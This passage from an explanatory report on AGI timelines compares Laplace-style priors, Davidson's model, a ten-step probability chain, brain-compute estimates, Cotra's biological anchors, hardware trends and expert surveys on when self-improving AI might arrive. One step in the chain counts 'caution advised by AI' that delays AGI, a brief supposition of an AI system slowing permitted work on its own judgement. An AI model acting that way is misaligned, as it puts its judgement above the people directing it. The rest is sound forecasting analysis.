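Davidson's overall forecast gives 30% weight to each of the three definitions of a trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. After adjusting these weights for the failure so far, he gets a probability of about 8% for AGI by 2036. Other inputs that he finds plausible give 1% to 18%. If the yearly chance of success is constant, 8% over sixteen years is about 5% over ten, for AGI by any route.

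### When should failure start to lower the estimate?

In 2011 a user of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, raised this problem in a thread titled *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* Suppose you estimate the probability of an AI takeoff in the next ten years. Technology keeps improving, so your estimate will presumably be higher in ten years, and higher again ten years after that. If no takeoff happens, should you at some point start lowering it?

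Under Laplace's rule the estimate falls every year from the first, because the chance per year is fixed and failure is the only evidence. Other assumptions give quite different answers. One commenter started with a 90% probability that AI would ever arrive, spread it over future dates, and calculated how much should remain if no AI had appeared. Others suggested different ways of spreading it. These calculations don't quite answer the original question, which was about the *next ten years*, so the last column of the table uses the same assumptions to answer it.

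| When AI arrives, if it ever does | Belief that it ever will, if none by 2050 | Same, if none by 2099 | Highest ten-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely in any year from 2000 to 2100 | 82% | 8% | 47%, in 2090 |
| Bell curve around 2050, standard deviation 10 years | 82% | 0.0004% | 58%, around 2054 |
| Constant hazard from 2000, average wait 50 years | 77% | 55% | 16%, in 2000 |
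| Five breakthroughs in sequence, average total wait 50 years | 80% | 22% | 29%, in the mid-2050s |

In the first row, ninety years of failure *raise* the ten-year probability. Failure lowers the probability that AI will ever arrive, but it also concentrates the remaining probability in fewer years, and until 2090 the second effect is stronger. With a constant hazard, this concentration doesn't happen, so the estimate falls gradually from the start. With five breakthroughs in sequence, an early failure means little, since nobody expected all five to come quickly.

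The turning point therefore depends on which years the forecaster thought most likely. The passing of 2020 counted heavily against Yudkowsky's curve of October 2001, which had 95% of its probability before then, but very little against the median of 2040 given at the 2009 conference on general intelligence.

Some other answers in the thread didn't depend on the shape of a curve. One person wouldn't lower the estimate while progress continued and no huge new barrier appeared. Another would start taking fundamental doubts about AI seriously if fifty more years passed without human-like AI and without an obvious obstacle, such as a collapse of civilisation. A third listed what programs could already do in 2011, from playing chess to translating speech, and doubted that any of it was much evidence about explosive self-improvement.

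### Progress that the rule leaves out

These people disagreed about what the progress meant, but they all thought it mattered. The main objection to rules like Laplace's is that they leave progress out. The only research result they use is that nobody has built AGI. For the same number of trials, such a rule would give the same forecast whether AI had made no progress since 1956 or were now one small step from AGI.

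Davidson's framework leaves out evidence about how close AGI is. He lists this first among its weaknesses and says that for some people such evidence will matter most. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term figures too high, because the best AI systems were nowhere near as capable as AGI. The rule's figure for 2000, 18% with $p$ at 1/2, is too high for the same reason, since no program could then do anything like a researcher's work. By 2026 AI was already speeding up parts of AI research, which the rule also can't take into account, so its answer may now be too low.

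A more basic objection is that AI research has no clear-cut "first trial", let alone one with a sensible probability attached. A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a 2022 guide to the report by the research group Epoch AI, argued this and called the method useless. A year of research is indeed unlike a throw of the dice, because work in the early years mostly prepares for later work.

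Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to spread probability over how much effort AGI will take, and that his choice of inputs affects the result much more than the trials do. He also tested models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. These give much lower probabilities at first, but after a few decades they agree with his main model to within a factor of two, because they treat the number of remaining steps as unknown and possibly just one. This defence works for his isolated observer, but somebody who has followed the field knows something about how many steps are left and should use it.

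Laplace-type rules give a starting estimate, to be raised or lowered as progress becomes visible. Even after decades of failure, they can give a ten-year probability of several percent.

### Multiplying ten requirements

The other way to calculate a low probability takes the obstacles into account. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) took this approach in a contest in which Open Philanthropy asked for arguments about the chance of AGI by 2043. The judges had put that chance at between about 10% and 45%. Both men worked in AI, Ari Allyn-Feuer as a director of AI products at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders, who had a doctorate in applied physics, as a research engineer at OpenAI.

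Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast a very demanding event. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders take this to include physical work, set the cost limit at $25 an hour, and require that the systems already be in use on a large scale. An AI that was as intelligent as a person, wrote best-selling books and advised governments would not count if it cost too much to run. They call the event "transformative AGI", break it into ten steps, and estimate the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones succeed.

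| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
| Caution advised by AI does not delay it | 90% | 0.67% |
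| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

Some of these figures are themselves calculated by multiplying other estimates. For war, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders start from other forecasters' estimates of the chance of a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, and of a war between great powers. They estimate a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042 if the world is on course for transformative AGI, and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline. This leaves a 70% chance that war does not derail AGI. The 60% for algorithms is a looser estimate that weighs promising progress against long delays in self-driving cars and a decade of failed attempts to simulate a worm with 302 neurons.

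None of these probabilities looks outrageous, and six of the ten are either within a few points of 50% or at least 70%. Yet their product is 0.4%, far below what the judges or the authors had expected.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying is the correct way to combine probabilities like these. For any three events,

$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A \text{ and } B).$$

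Critics call the mistake people tend to make when assigning a probability to each requirement the "multiple-stage fallacy." According to *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, people find middling probabilities reasonable, so if someone divides an event into enough stages and slightly underestimates the probability of each, the product will be tiny even though every number in it looks moderate.

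The underestimates often come from forgetting that the probability of each step should assume the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination at about 2%, reasoning that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. But a candidate who has survived five stages is probably much stronger than he seemed at the start, so his chance of surviving the sixth should be set higher than 50%. With chances of 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% at the six stages, his overall chance would have been 14%.

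Another error is to treat a step as necessary when there is a way around it. This error is more serious because changing the probabilities in the chain cannot add a missing route.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss both errors and believe they have avoided them. They argue that their steps don't assume any particular design for AGI. Their one strong assumption is that it will run on semiconductor chips and electricity. They also say they conditioned their estimates. For example, they would give a much lower probability to a massive expansion of chip production if they weren't assuming that AGI had arrived. To test their framework, they also apply it to 2100 and get 41%, which they take as evidence that the low figure for 2043 comes from the short deadline, not the method.

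The test for 2100 answers the objection that multiplying many steps must produce a low number. It can't show that the paper's 2043 estimates are conditioned correctly, and some of them look doubtful. The paper's case for a war derailing AGI relies heavily on the concentration of chip-making in Taiwan. But that step already assumes that chip production has grown massively, and much of the new capacity would probably be elsewhere. The list also includes five kinds of bad shock but no good ones, such as an investment boom or an international race. The first five steps leave a 99% chance that the world is not on track for transformative AGI by 2043. If unexpected good shocks had even a 3% chance of putting it on track in those cases, that would add almost three percentage points, about seven times the paper's original answer.

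A long critique in the comments on *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, the forum version, argued that the paper's case requires too many things to go right separately. The critique compared this to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above average by requiring each of the five to be above average. That method gives 1 in 32, but the true chance is 1 in 2, because a large surplus in one quantity can make up for a shortfall in another. Similarly, a much better AI algorithm needs less computing, so it could meet the cost limit on mediocre chips and would need fewer of them.

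One of the two authors replied that this objection misread them, because they had multiplied conditional probabilities, not separate ones. That is fair as an account of what they meant to do, and they did allow for some trade-offs by letting the cost step depend on both software and hardware. But the objection still has force for the rest of the list. If one underlying trend drives the first five steps, then when the hardest of them succeeds, the others probably do too. The two authors suggest in their paper that readers who believe this should keep the least likely step and set the others to 100%. Doing this for all five steps gives the technology a 16% chance, and multiplying that by the 38% chance of avoiding every derailment gives 6%.

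### Changing the steps

The estimate for the learning step is the most open to challenge. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave this step only a 40% chance because many human skills take years of real-world practice, with each attempt depending on the last, and AGIs may not have time to learn them all before 2043. The critic on the forum answered that a company could run tens of thousands of copies in parallel and pool what they learned, and that people pick up most new physical skills in tens of hours. The author who replied agreed with most of this and was "pretty open to updating higher here", but held that real-world experience would remain a bottleneck. He gave the example of self-driving cars, where companies had spent billions on test fleets because simulated driving wasn't enough.

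Suppose we accept the critic's argument and set the learning step to 100%, and also raise the cost step from 16% to, as an illustration, 50%, because the first AGI need not be cheap. The product rises from 0.4% to 3.1%, which is almost eight times as high but still low.

The definition of the event matters as much. An AI that matches people across nearly all *intellectual* work doesn't need cheap robots, and one such system can exist without a massive expansion of chip production. Dropping those two steps raises the estimate from 3.1% to 11%. Also dropping the steps for regulation and for caution advised by AI raises it to 18%, but that forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown. These estimates keep the original probabilities for wars, pandemics and depressions, although Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise anyone who expects AGI within five or ten years to lower those risks substantially.

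These figures cover the twenty years from 2023. They come from a few illustrative changes, so 11% is no better supported than 0.4%. The exercise does show that we can learn little from the original answer about AGI as most forecasters define it. Someone could accept all ten of the original probabilities and still think it quite likely that AI will match human researchers by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves expected "stunning advancements" in the period.

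Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's list also has no separate route for self-improvement, the event at issue here. The critic on the forum thought that if physical tasks proved very hard to automate, the main path would be for AI to automate research first and use that research to solve the rest. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had considered something like this and thought it unlikely before transformative AGI exists, citing two historical examples. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that powered them, but British economic growth per head never exceeded 1% a year in the eighteenth century. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips without any sudden jump in the rate of improvement. They add that millions of clever people already exist and only a tiny fraction work on AI or semiconductors, so the limit in 2023 was willingness to pay, not a shortage of clever people.

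The historical cases are a reasonable warning against assuming that feedback leads to an explosion, but they are weaker evidence about a technology that could take over the research that improves it, which steam engines could not do. The point about willingness to pay is also weaker if AI researchers become cheap to run. As with the slowing doublings discussed earlier, self-improvement could lead to AGI without being explosive. If it has even a modest chance of making the first three steps easier, the probabilities of all three should rise together.

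### One project or any project?

A low probability can also come from judging a single project instead of all of them. In 2001 there were excellent reasons to doubt that Yudkowsky's small institute would build a self-improving AI, but the forecast is about whether any computer in the world will do it.

Suppose there are twenty serious projects and each has a 0.5% chance of success within ten years. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that all twenty fail is $0.995^{20}$, or 90.5%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 9.5%. If they all succeed or fail together, because the same missing idea or shortage of chips limits them all, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 0.5%. The same estimate for each project can therefore give overall probabilities that differ by a factor of nineteen.

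Real projects fall somewhere in between. Their chances of success are linked because they hire from the same pool of people, read each other's papers and buy similar chips, but their methods and luck differ. One way to model this is to assume a 10% chance that the problem is solvable this decade and, if it is, an independent 5% chance that each project solves it. Each project still has a 0.5% chance overall, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 6.4%. If the problem has only a 1% chance of being solvable but each project would then have a 50% chance of solving it, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1%. Adding more projects in this second case barely raises that chance, because the main doubt is whether the problem is solvable this decade.

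Forecasters can also err toward optimism by listing many routes to AGI and adding up their chances as if the routes had nothing in common. Even the length of a list can mislead. In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe twenty futures without transformative AGI and two with it, and note that giving each equal weight would put the probability of transformative AGI at 9%. They concede that the same method would have given 91% if they had written twenty futures with it and two without.

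Neither calculation in this section needs adjusting for the number of projects, because both already cover the whole field. A trial in Davidson's model is a year of work, or a 1% increase in research or computing, across the field, and the ten-step calculation uses the probability that anybody completes each step. Multiplying either result by the number of AI companies would count the same chances twice. A forecast about a single laboratory or design does need adjusting to apply to the whole field, and the size of the adjustment depends on how much of the uncertainty is common to all projects.

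## Have computers been powerful enough?

Many forecasters have started from computing power because people have measured and projected it for decades. They estimate how many operations a human brain performs each second, project when a computer will match it, and treat that as the earliest or most likely date for AGI. The hardware projections have been fairly accurate, but AGI did not arrive when the hardware did.

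### What does a brain compute?

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did something similar. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes $10^9$ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so matching it takes about $10^{14}$ instructions per second.

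Moravec, a roboticist, checked this figure against Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer with a thirtieth of the power he estimated for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody knows the real fraction. Moravec's estimate had also grown over the years. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls starting at $10^{12}$ in the 1970s, moving to $10^{13}$ in the 1980s when he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons, and reaching $10^{14}$ when he scaled by volume.

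Bostrom took Moravec's $10^{14}$ as a lower limit and calculated an upper one. He multiplied $10^{11}$ neurons by 5,000 synapses (connections between neurons) per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is $2.5 \times 10^{17}$, which he rounded to $10^{17}$. This upper figure allows programs to simulate each neuron. The lower one requires them to imitate a thousand neurons as a single unit. Bostrom saw a problem with relying on the lower figure. If people can only work out how to build these units by first building a whole brain, they will already have human-level AI by then.

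*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) estimates that the human brain performs $2 \times 10^{16}$ calculations per second, based on 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second in each connection. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to Kurzweil's 2005 book, gives $10^{16}$ calculations per second for reproducing what each brain region does and $10^{19}$ for simulating the detailed behaviour of every neuron and connection.

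Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude would move his dates by relatively few years. A thousandfold error moves the date by ten years if computing power doubles every year, and by fifteen if it doubles every 18 months. A shift that size hardly matters in a forecast about the whole century, but it can make a ten-year forecast completely wrong.

The most careful review came later. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and measured computing in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, per second. He asked how much would be *enough* to do what a brain does. Counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many bricks are enough to build one, but a better design might need fewer. He considered four methods:

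- *Modelling the mechanisms.* The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, and its neurons fire about 0.1 to 1 times a second, which gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each signal gives $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second. Carlsmith gives this method the most weight.
- *Scaling up from one part.* Moravec's retina figure gives $10^{12}$ to $10^{15}$ for the whole brain, depending on how one scales it. But the retina does much more than detect edges and motion, and neural networks that predict its output suggest $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$. Networks that classify images suggest $10^{13}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$.
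- *Physical limits.* Erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. An ideal computer using the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about $7 \times 10^{21}$ ordinary FLOP per second. This isn't a strict limit on what is needed to match a brain, because the brain may not compute in that way.
- *Communication.* Comparisons of how fast brains and computers move information give anything from under $10^{14}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$. Carlsmith did not check these estimates.

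He concluded that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. He put the chance that a computer would need more than $10^{21}$ FLOP per second at less than 10%.

### When did computers pass these estimates?

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers by how fast they solve a very large set of linear equations. The table shows the top score in each year's November list divided separately by four of the brain estimates.

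| Year and machine | FLOP per second | Moravec, $10^{14}$ | Carlsmith, $10^{15}$ | Kurzweil, $2 \times 10^{16}$ | Bostrom's upper limit, $10^{17}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000, ASCI White | $4.9 \times 10^{12}$ | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.0002 | 0.00005 |
| 2010, Tianhe-1A | $2.6 \times 10^{15}$ | 26 | 2.6 | 0.13 | 0.026 |
| 2020, Fugaku | $4.4 \times 10^{17}$ | 4,400 | 440 | 22 | 4.4 |
| 2026, LineShine | $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 22,000 | 2,200 | 110 | 22 |

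The fastest supercomputer passed $10^{14}$ operations per second in 2005, $10^{15}$ in 2008, $2 \times 10^{16}$ in 2013 and $10^{17}$ in 2018. Bostrom had correctly projected that computers would reach his lower limit, $10^{14}$, between 2004 and 2008 and his upper limit, $10^{17}$, between 2015 and 2024. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010, which was three years too early.

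These ratios are rough, partly because Moravec counted instructions, not FLOP. The conversion that Grace (2015) used would put his estimate at about $4 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per second. The ratios also depend on number format. TOP500 scores measure arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, while AI chips mostly use 16 bits or fewer, which lets them do many more operations per second. A machine's TOP500 rank is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness for AI. LineShine, a Chinese machine without specialised AI chips, gained little from lower precision. IT-Online's *Chinese debutant is world’s most powerful supercomputer* (2026) reports that it reached $7.9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP per second on a mixed-precision test, which was 3.6 times its TOP500 score but only enough for fourth place.

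### Why didn't AGI follow?

When Bostrom updated his paper in October 2005, he noted that the fastest computer had exceeded Moravec's estimate and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. In March 2008 he still knew of none.

One explanation is that AI researchers couldn't use those machines. Moravec had predicted this in 1998, when he saw little reason to tie up a $20 million computer imitating one person while millions of inexpensive people were available. He expected human-like machines to make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he projected for the 2020s. Bostrom allowed up to ten years between the first sufficiently powerful supercomputer and one that AI researchers could use. That delay accounts for the years just after 2005, but by 2020, according to Carlsmith, a chip costing about $10,000 could perform up to $10^{14}$ FLOP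 per second.

The estimates could also be too low. Carlsmith is uncertain enough to allow for this, but the brain would have to require far more computing power than most of his methods suggest. The simpler explanation is that having powerful enough hardware doesn't provide the software. Kurzweil had called hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition", and Moravec also relied on separate arguments about software.

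Failures to build AGI count for less if they came before computers were powerful enough. Bostrom argued that AI couldn't have succeeded in the 1970s, when computers were about as powerful as an insect's nervous system. Between the mid-1960s and the late 1980s computing became much cheaper, but AI budgets shrank just as fast, so researchers moved from ten-million-dollar machines to ten-thousand-dollar workstations with no more power. If AGI was impossible before 2005 for lack of hardware, a forecaster using Laplace's rule should count failures only from that year. Starting from a first-year chance of 1/2, this raises the ten-year probability at the end of 2026 from 12% to 31%. Starting from 1/300, it raises it only from 2.6% to 3.0%. The failures since 2005 are better evidence that the software is hard, because a lack of computing power is less likely to explain them.

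### Turning hardware dates into probabilities

In the late 2000s the Singularity Institute built The Uncertain Future, a web calculator for people who were unsure about all of these quantities. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, users gave their beliefs about whether human-level AI was possible on non-biological computers, how long Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) would continue, how much computing a simulated brain would need, and how soon neuroscience could supply the design. They could also allow for AI designed without copying the brain, for catastrophes, and for embryo selection that produced cleverer researchers. The model ran forward until it reached human-level AI, a catastrophe or the year 2070.

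For most quantities, users entered a best guess and a spread in orders of magnitude. Suppose someone's best guess was that a simulated brain needs $10^{17}$ FLOP per second, with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. If an affordable machine performed $10^{15}$ in 2010 and became ten times faster every five years, the chance of having enough hardware would be 16% in 2010, 50% in 2020 and 84% in 2030. If this person also gave neuroscience a 20% chance of being ready by 2020, multiplying 50% by 20% would give a 10% chance of a simulated brain by then. (All these inputs are invented.)

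That multiplication assumes the two uncertainties are independent, which the calculator's makers admitted was wrong. If engineers have to copy the brain neuron by neuron, for example, they will need both more computing and better scans. The error matters most for early dates. If hardware and neuroscience each have a 10% chance of being ready by some early year, the chance of both is 1% if they are independent but could be as high as 10% if they depend on the same facts. The calculator could therefore give too low a probability for the next ten years even if a user's individual answers were all reasonable. It also gave too little weight to very long delays, because all the technologies might take longer than expected.

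### From running a mind to training one

Modern AI systems learn their abilities during training, which requires running the system an enormous number of times. A computer may therefore be able to run a human-level system long before anyone can afford to train one. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, based her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, on this difference. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

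An "anchor" is a biological quantity used to guess how much computing training would take. Cotra gave each anchor a weight.

| Anchor | What it assumes about training | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | It takes about as much computing as a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The tasks last from minutes to several days | 30% |
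| Neural network, long horizon | The tasks last from weeks to years | 15% |
| Genome | The network has about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and gets feedback over very long periods | 10% |
| Evolution | It takes as much computing as all animal nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10% |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that none of these amounts would be enough.

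The anchors differ enormously. A brain that performs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, performs $10^{24}$ FLOP in total, before any allowance for machines learning less efficiently. Cotra's figure for evolution was about $10^{41}$ FLOP. The neural network anchors depend most on the horizon, which is how long the system has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did. If each attempt takes a thousand times longer, the same number of attempts requires a thousand times more computing.

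Cotra spread her belief about the computing required over many orders of magnitude around each anchor and combined these curves using the weights. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two or three years. To project the largest affordable training run, she assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on one run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years until it reached about 1% of the largest economy's output. Her probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of the combined curve that lies below the amount of computing affordable that year. It was about 10% by 2031 and 50% by 2052, so in 2020 the ten-year probability was just under 10%.

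In August 2022 Cotra moved her personal median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036, which implies a ten-year probability of a little over 20%. One reason was that she now had a lower bar in mind, a system that could automate AI research, and thought training on short tasks might be enough to produce it. Faster research could then lead to progress in other fields. She had also seen AI improve faster than she expected, with no clear sign that larger training runs had stopped helping.

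### Does biology tell us anything?

Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* attacked the whole approach, arguing that a brain and an AI system use computing so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Engineers' designs can be thousands of times less efficient than nature's in one decade and better a few decades later, so he expected any fixed comparison with biology to fail. He added that a new idea can suddenly cut the computing required by a large factor, which an assumption of steady halving cannot represent. He expected AGI sooner than Cotra's median because he thought somebody would find such an idea before training runs reached most of her anchors.

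Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors remain useful as a loose upper limit on the date. He argued that if people can afford to train networks on a scale comparable to the biological processes that produced intelligence, brute force has a serious chance of working even without a great insight. Finding the insight earlier would bring the date forward. This is a good answer to people who think AGI must be a century away, but it doesn't show that the middle of Cotra's distribution is right.

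In another reply, the researcher Carl Shulman suggested that better hardware drives the discovery of better algorithms. Researchers can test more ideas when computing is cheap, and some ideas work only on large machines. If so, new methods would arrive roughly in step with improvements in hardware. But many newer algorithms would have beaten the old ones even on old machines, which suggests that thinking of them was a real obstacle.

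Yudkowsky's objection gives a strong reason to widen Cotra's distribution in both directions. If AGI depends on a new idea, researchers might find it next year, or they might have ample computing power for decades without finding it, just as mathematicians have spent decades on some famous conjectures without proving them. Moving the distribution earlier would require separate evidence that the idea is close.

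The anchors also raise a practical doubt, because they estimate how much computing training would take but don't specify what the system would practise on. Millions of graded examples are harder to supply for longer and vaguer tasks, such as running a research project. There is also no obvious scale for Cotra's comparison of a DeepMind program that plays *StarCraft* with a honeybee. Cotra thought the program used about as much computing to run as the bee's brain and seemed about as impressive.

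### If software comes last

Hardware can affect what happens after AGI arrives, even when it doesn't determine the date. In 2010 Shulman and Anders Sandberg compared two cases in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. If hardware is the last obstacle, the first human-level AI will need the largest computer in the world and may run slowly, and more copies will have to wait for more machines. If software is the last obstacle, hardware will have kept improving in the meantime, so the first human-level program could run in many copies, or much faster than a person, almost as soon as it works.

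Foresight Institute's *Early retirement how soon* calls the spare capacity in this second case an "overhang". Going by Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, Blue Gene/L could have run about a quarter of a human-level mind in 2005, and LineShine could run about 2,200 minds in 2026. A longer wait for the software therefore makes self-improvement less likely to start within a given ten years, but more abrupt if it does, because thousands of AI researchers could be working from the first day.

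A participant in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, an online discussion of Bostrom's later book on the subject, doubted that the overhang would matter much, thinking it was probably used up already and could in any case give only a single boost. Current conditions partly support this view. AI companies buy chips as fast as manufacturers can make them, so there is no great store of idle machines. But a company could switch many of the machines that answer customers' questions to research if AI systems became good enough researchers to justify it. The boost would be limited, particularly since those systems would also need computing power for their experiments.

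### What can hardware still rule out?

Supercomputer rankings no longer show how much computing is available for AI. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reports that only 27 new machines entered the TOP500 in November 2026, the fewest since the list began in 1993, because so much hardware now goes to AI data centres. The combined score of all 500 machines was about $2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP per second.

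Epoch AI counts AI data centres in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip that performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its November 2026 estimate for the biggest known sites was the equivalent of 15.8 million H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026). That is about $1.6 \times 10^{22}$ operations per second, in theory enough to match 16 million brains at Carlsmith's central figure. The two largest sites, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together had the equivalent of about 2.1 million H100s. At least one of them therefore has a rated speed of about $10^{21}$ operations per second, which Carlsmith thought was very likely more than enough to match a brain.

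Training runs have grown similarly. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train. A site rated at $10^{21}$ operations per second could perform about $3.5 \times 10^{27}$ operations in 100 days at 40% of that speed. That is 3,500 times Cotra's unadjusted figure for the computation in a human lifetime, so a lack of computing power wouldn't prevent AGI if a method could learn at least a thousandth as efficiently as a person.

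Hardware limits can rule out the methods that need the most computation. According to ITPro, Epoch AI found in February 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. If the largest training run grew at that rate for ten years, it would be about 9,500 times larger, at $3 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. Repeating evolution would still take billions of times more computation than that, by Cotra's estimate of $10^{41}$ FLOP. Better algorithms, improving at the rate she assumed, would reduce the requirement only about ten- to thirtyfold over the decade.

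Even $3 \times 10^{31}$ is probably too high, because of the cost and electricity required. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, it falls 16-fold in ten years. Spending on the largest site would then have to rise about 600-fold to pay for a 9,500-fold increase in computing power. Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026) mentions a SpaceX plan to invest more than $74 billion in two computing campuses. Six hundred times that is over $44 trillion, well above the annual output of the United States. Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at about 946 megawatts in September 2026. If energy efficiency also improved 16-fold, a site with 9,500 times the computing power would use more electricity than the whole United States does now.

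Chips are already a constraint. ITPro reports shortages of memory and other components as the largest cloud companies buy up supplies. Growth in computing will therefore have to slow well before the ten years end, unless chips improve much faster than these calculations assume or AI itself makes the economy far larger. If more computing drives AI progress, the chance of self-improving general AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, may be higher in the next few years than in the early 2030s.

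## What have surveys, panels and forecasting platforms said?

Computing power alone doesn't narrow down the date of AGI much, so forecasters also have to rely on judgement. Since 2012 several groups have collected judgements from many people, some repeating the same questions for years. Most of the questions are about when machines will match or exceed people by any route, so the answers give an upper limit on the probability of AGI through RSI. A few are about self-improvement itself.

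### The series since 2012

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, polled four groups between November 2012 and May 2013: attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of two linked conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most cited living authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

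AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It invites researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. Its definition of HLMI is harder to meet because unaided machines must be able to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey and compares it with the earlier two. The latest results, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main figures.

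The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, held a tournament in 2022 that brought together superforecasters and specialists on AI and other dangers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues published the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, the institute's panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists who answer questions every month. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives the panel's AGI forecasts from April and May 2026. Metaculus is a website where anyone can post a forecast and revise it later.

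| Forecast and fieldwork | Respondents | Response rate | Event | 10% year | Median year | Ten-year probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 31% | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 10% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 21% | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2025 | 2061 | 11% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | 17% | Same | 2029 | 2060 | 15% |
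| Tournament, 2022 | 89 superforecasters | Recruited | Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 | 2% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2027 | 2047 | 25% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Same | — | 2042 | 32% |
| LEAP, April–May 2026 | Panel of experts | Standing panel | Most panellists agree that AGI exists | — | 2050, if before 2100 | 9–20% |
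| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | About 1,900 | Open to all | One AI system passes a fixed set of tests | — | 2032 | 67–84% |

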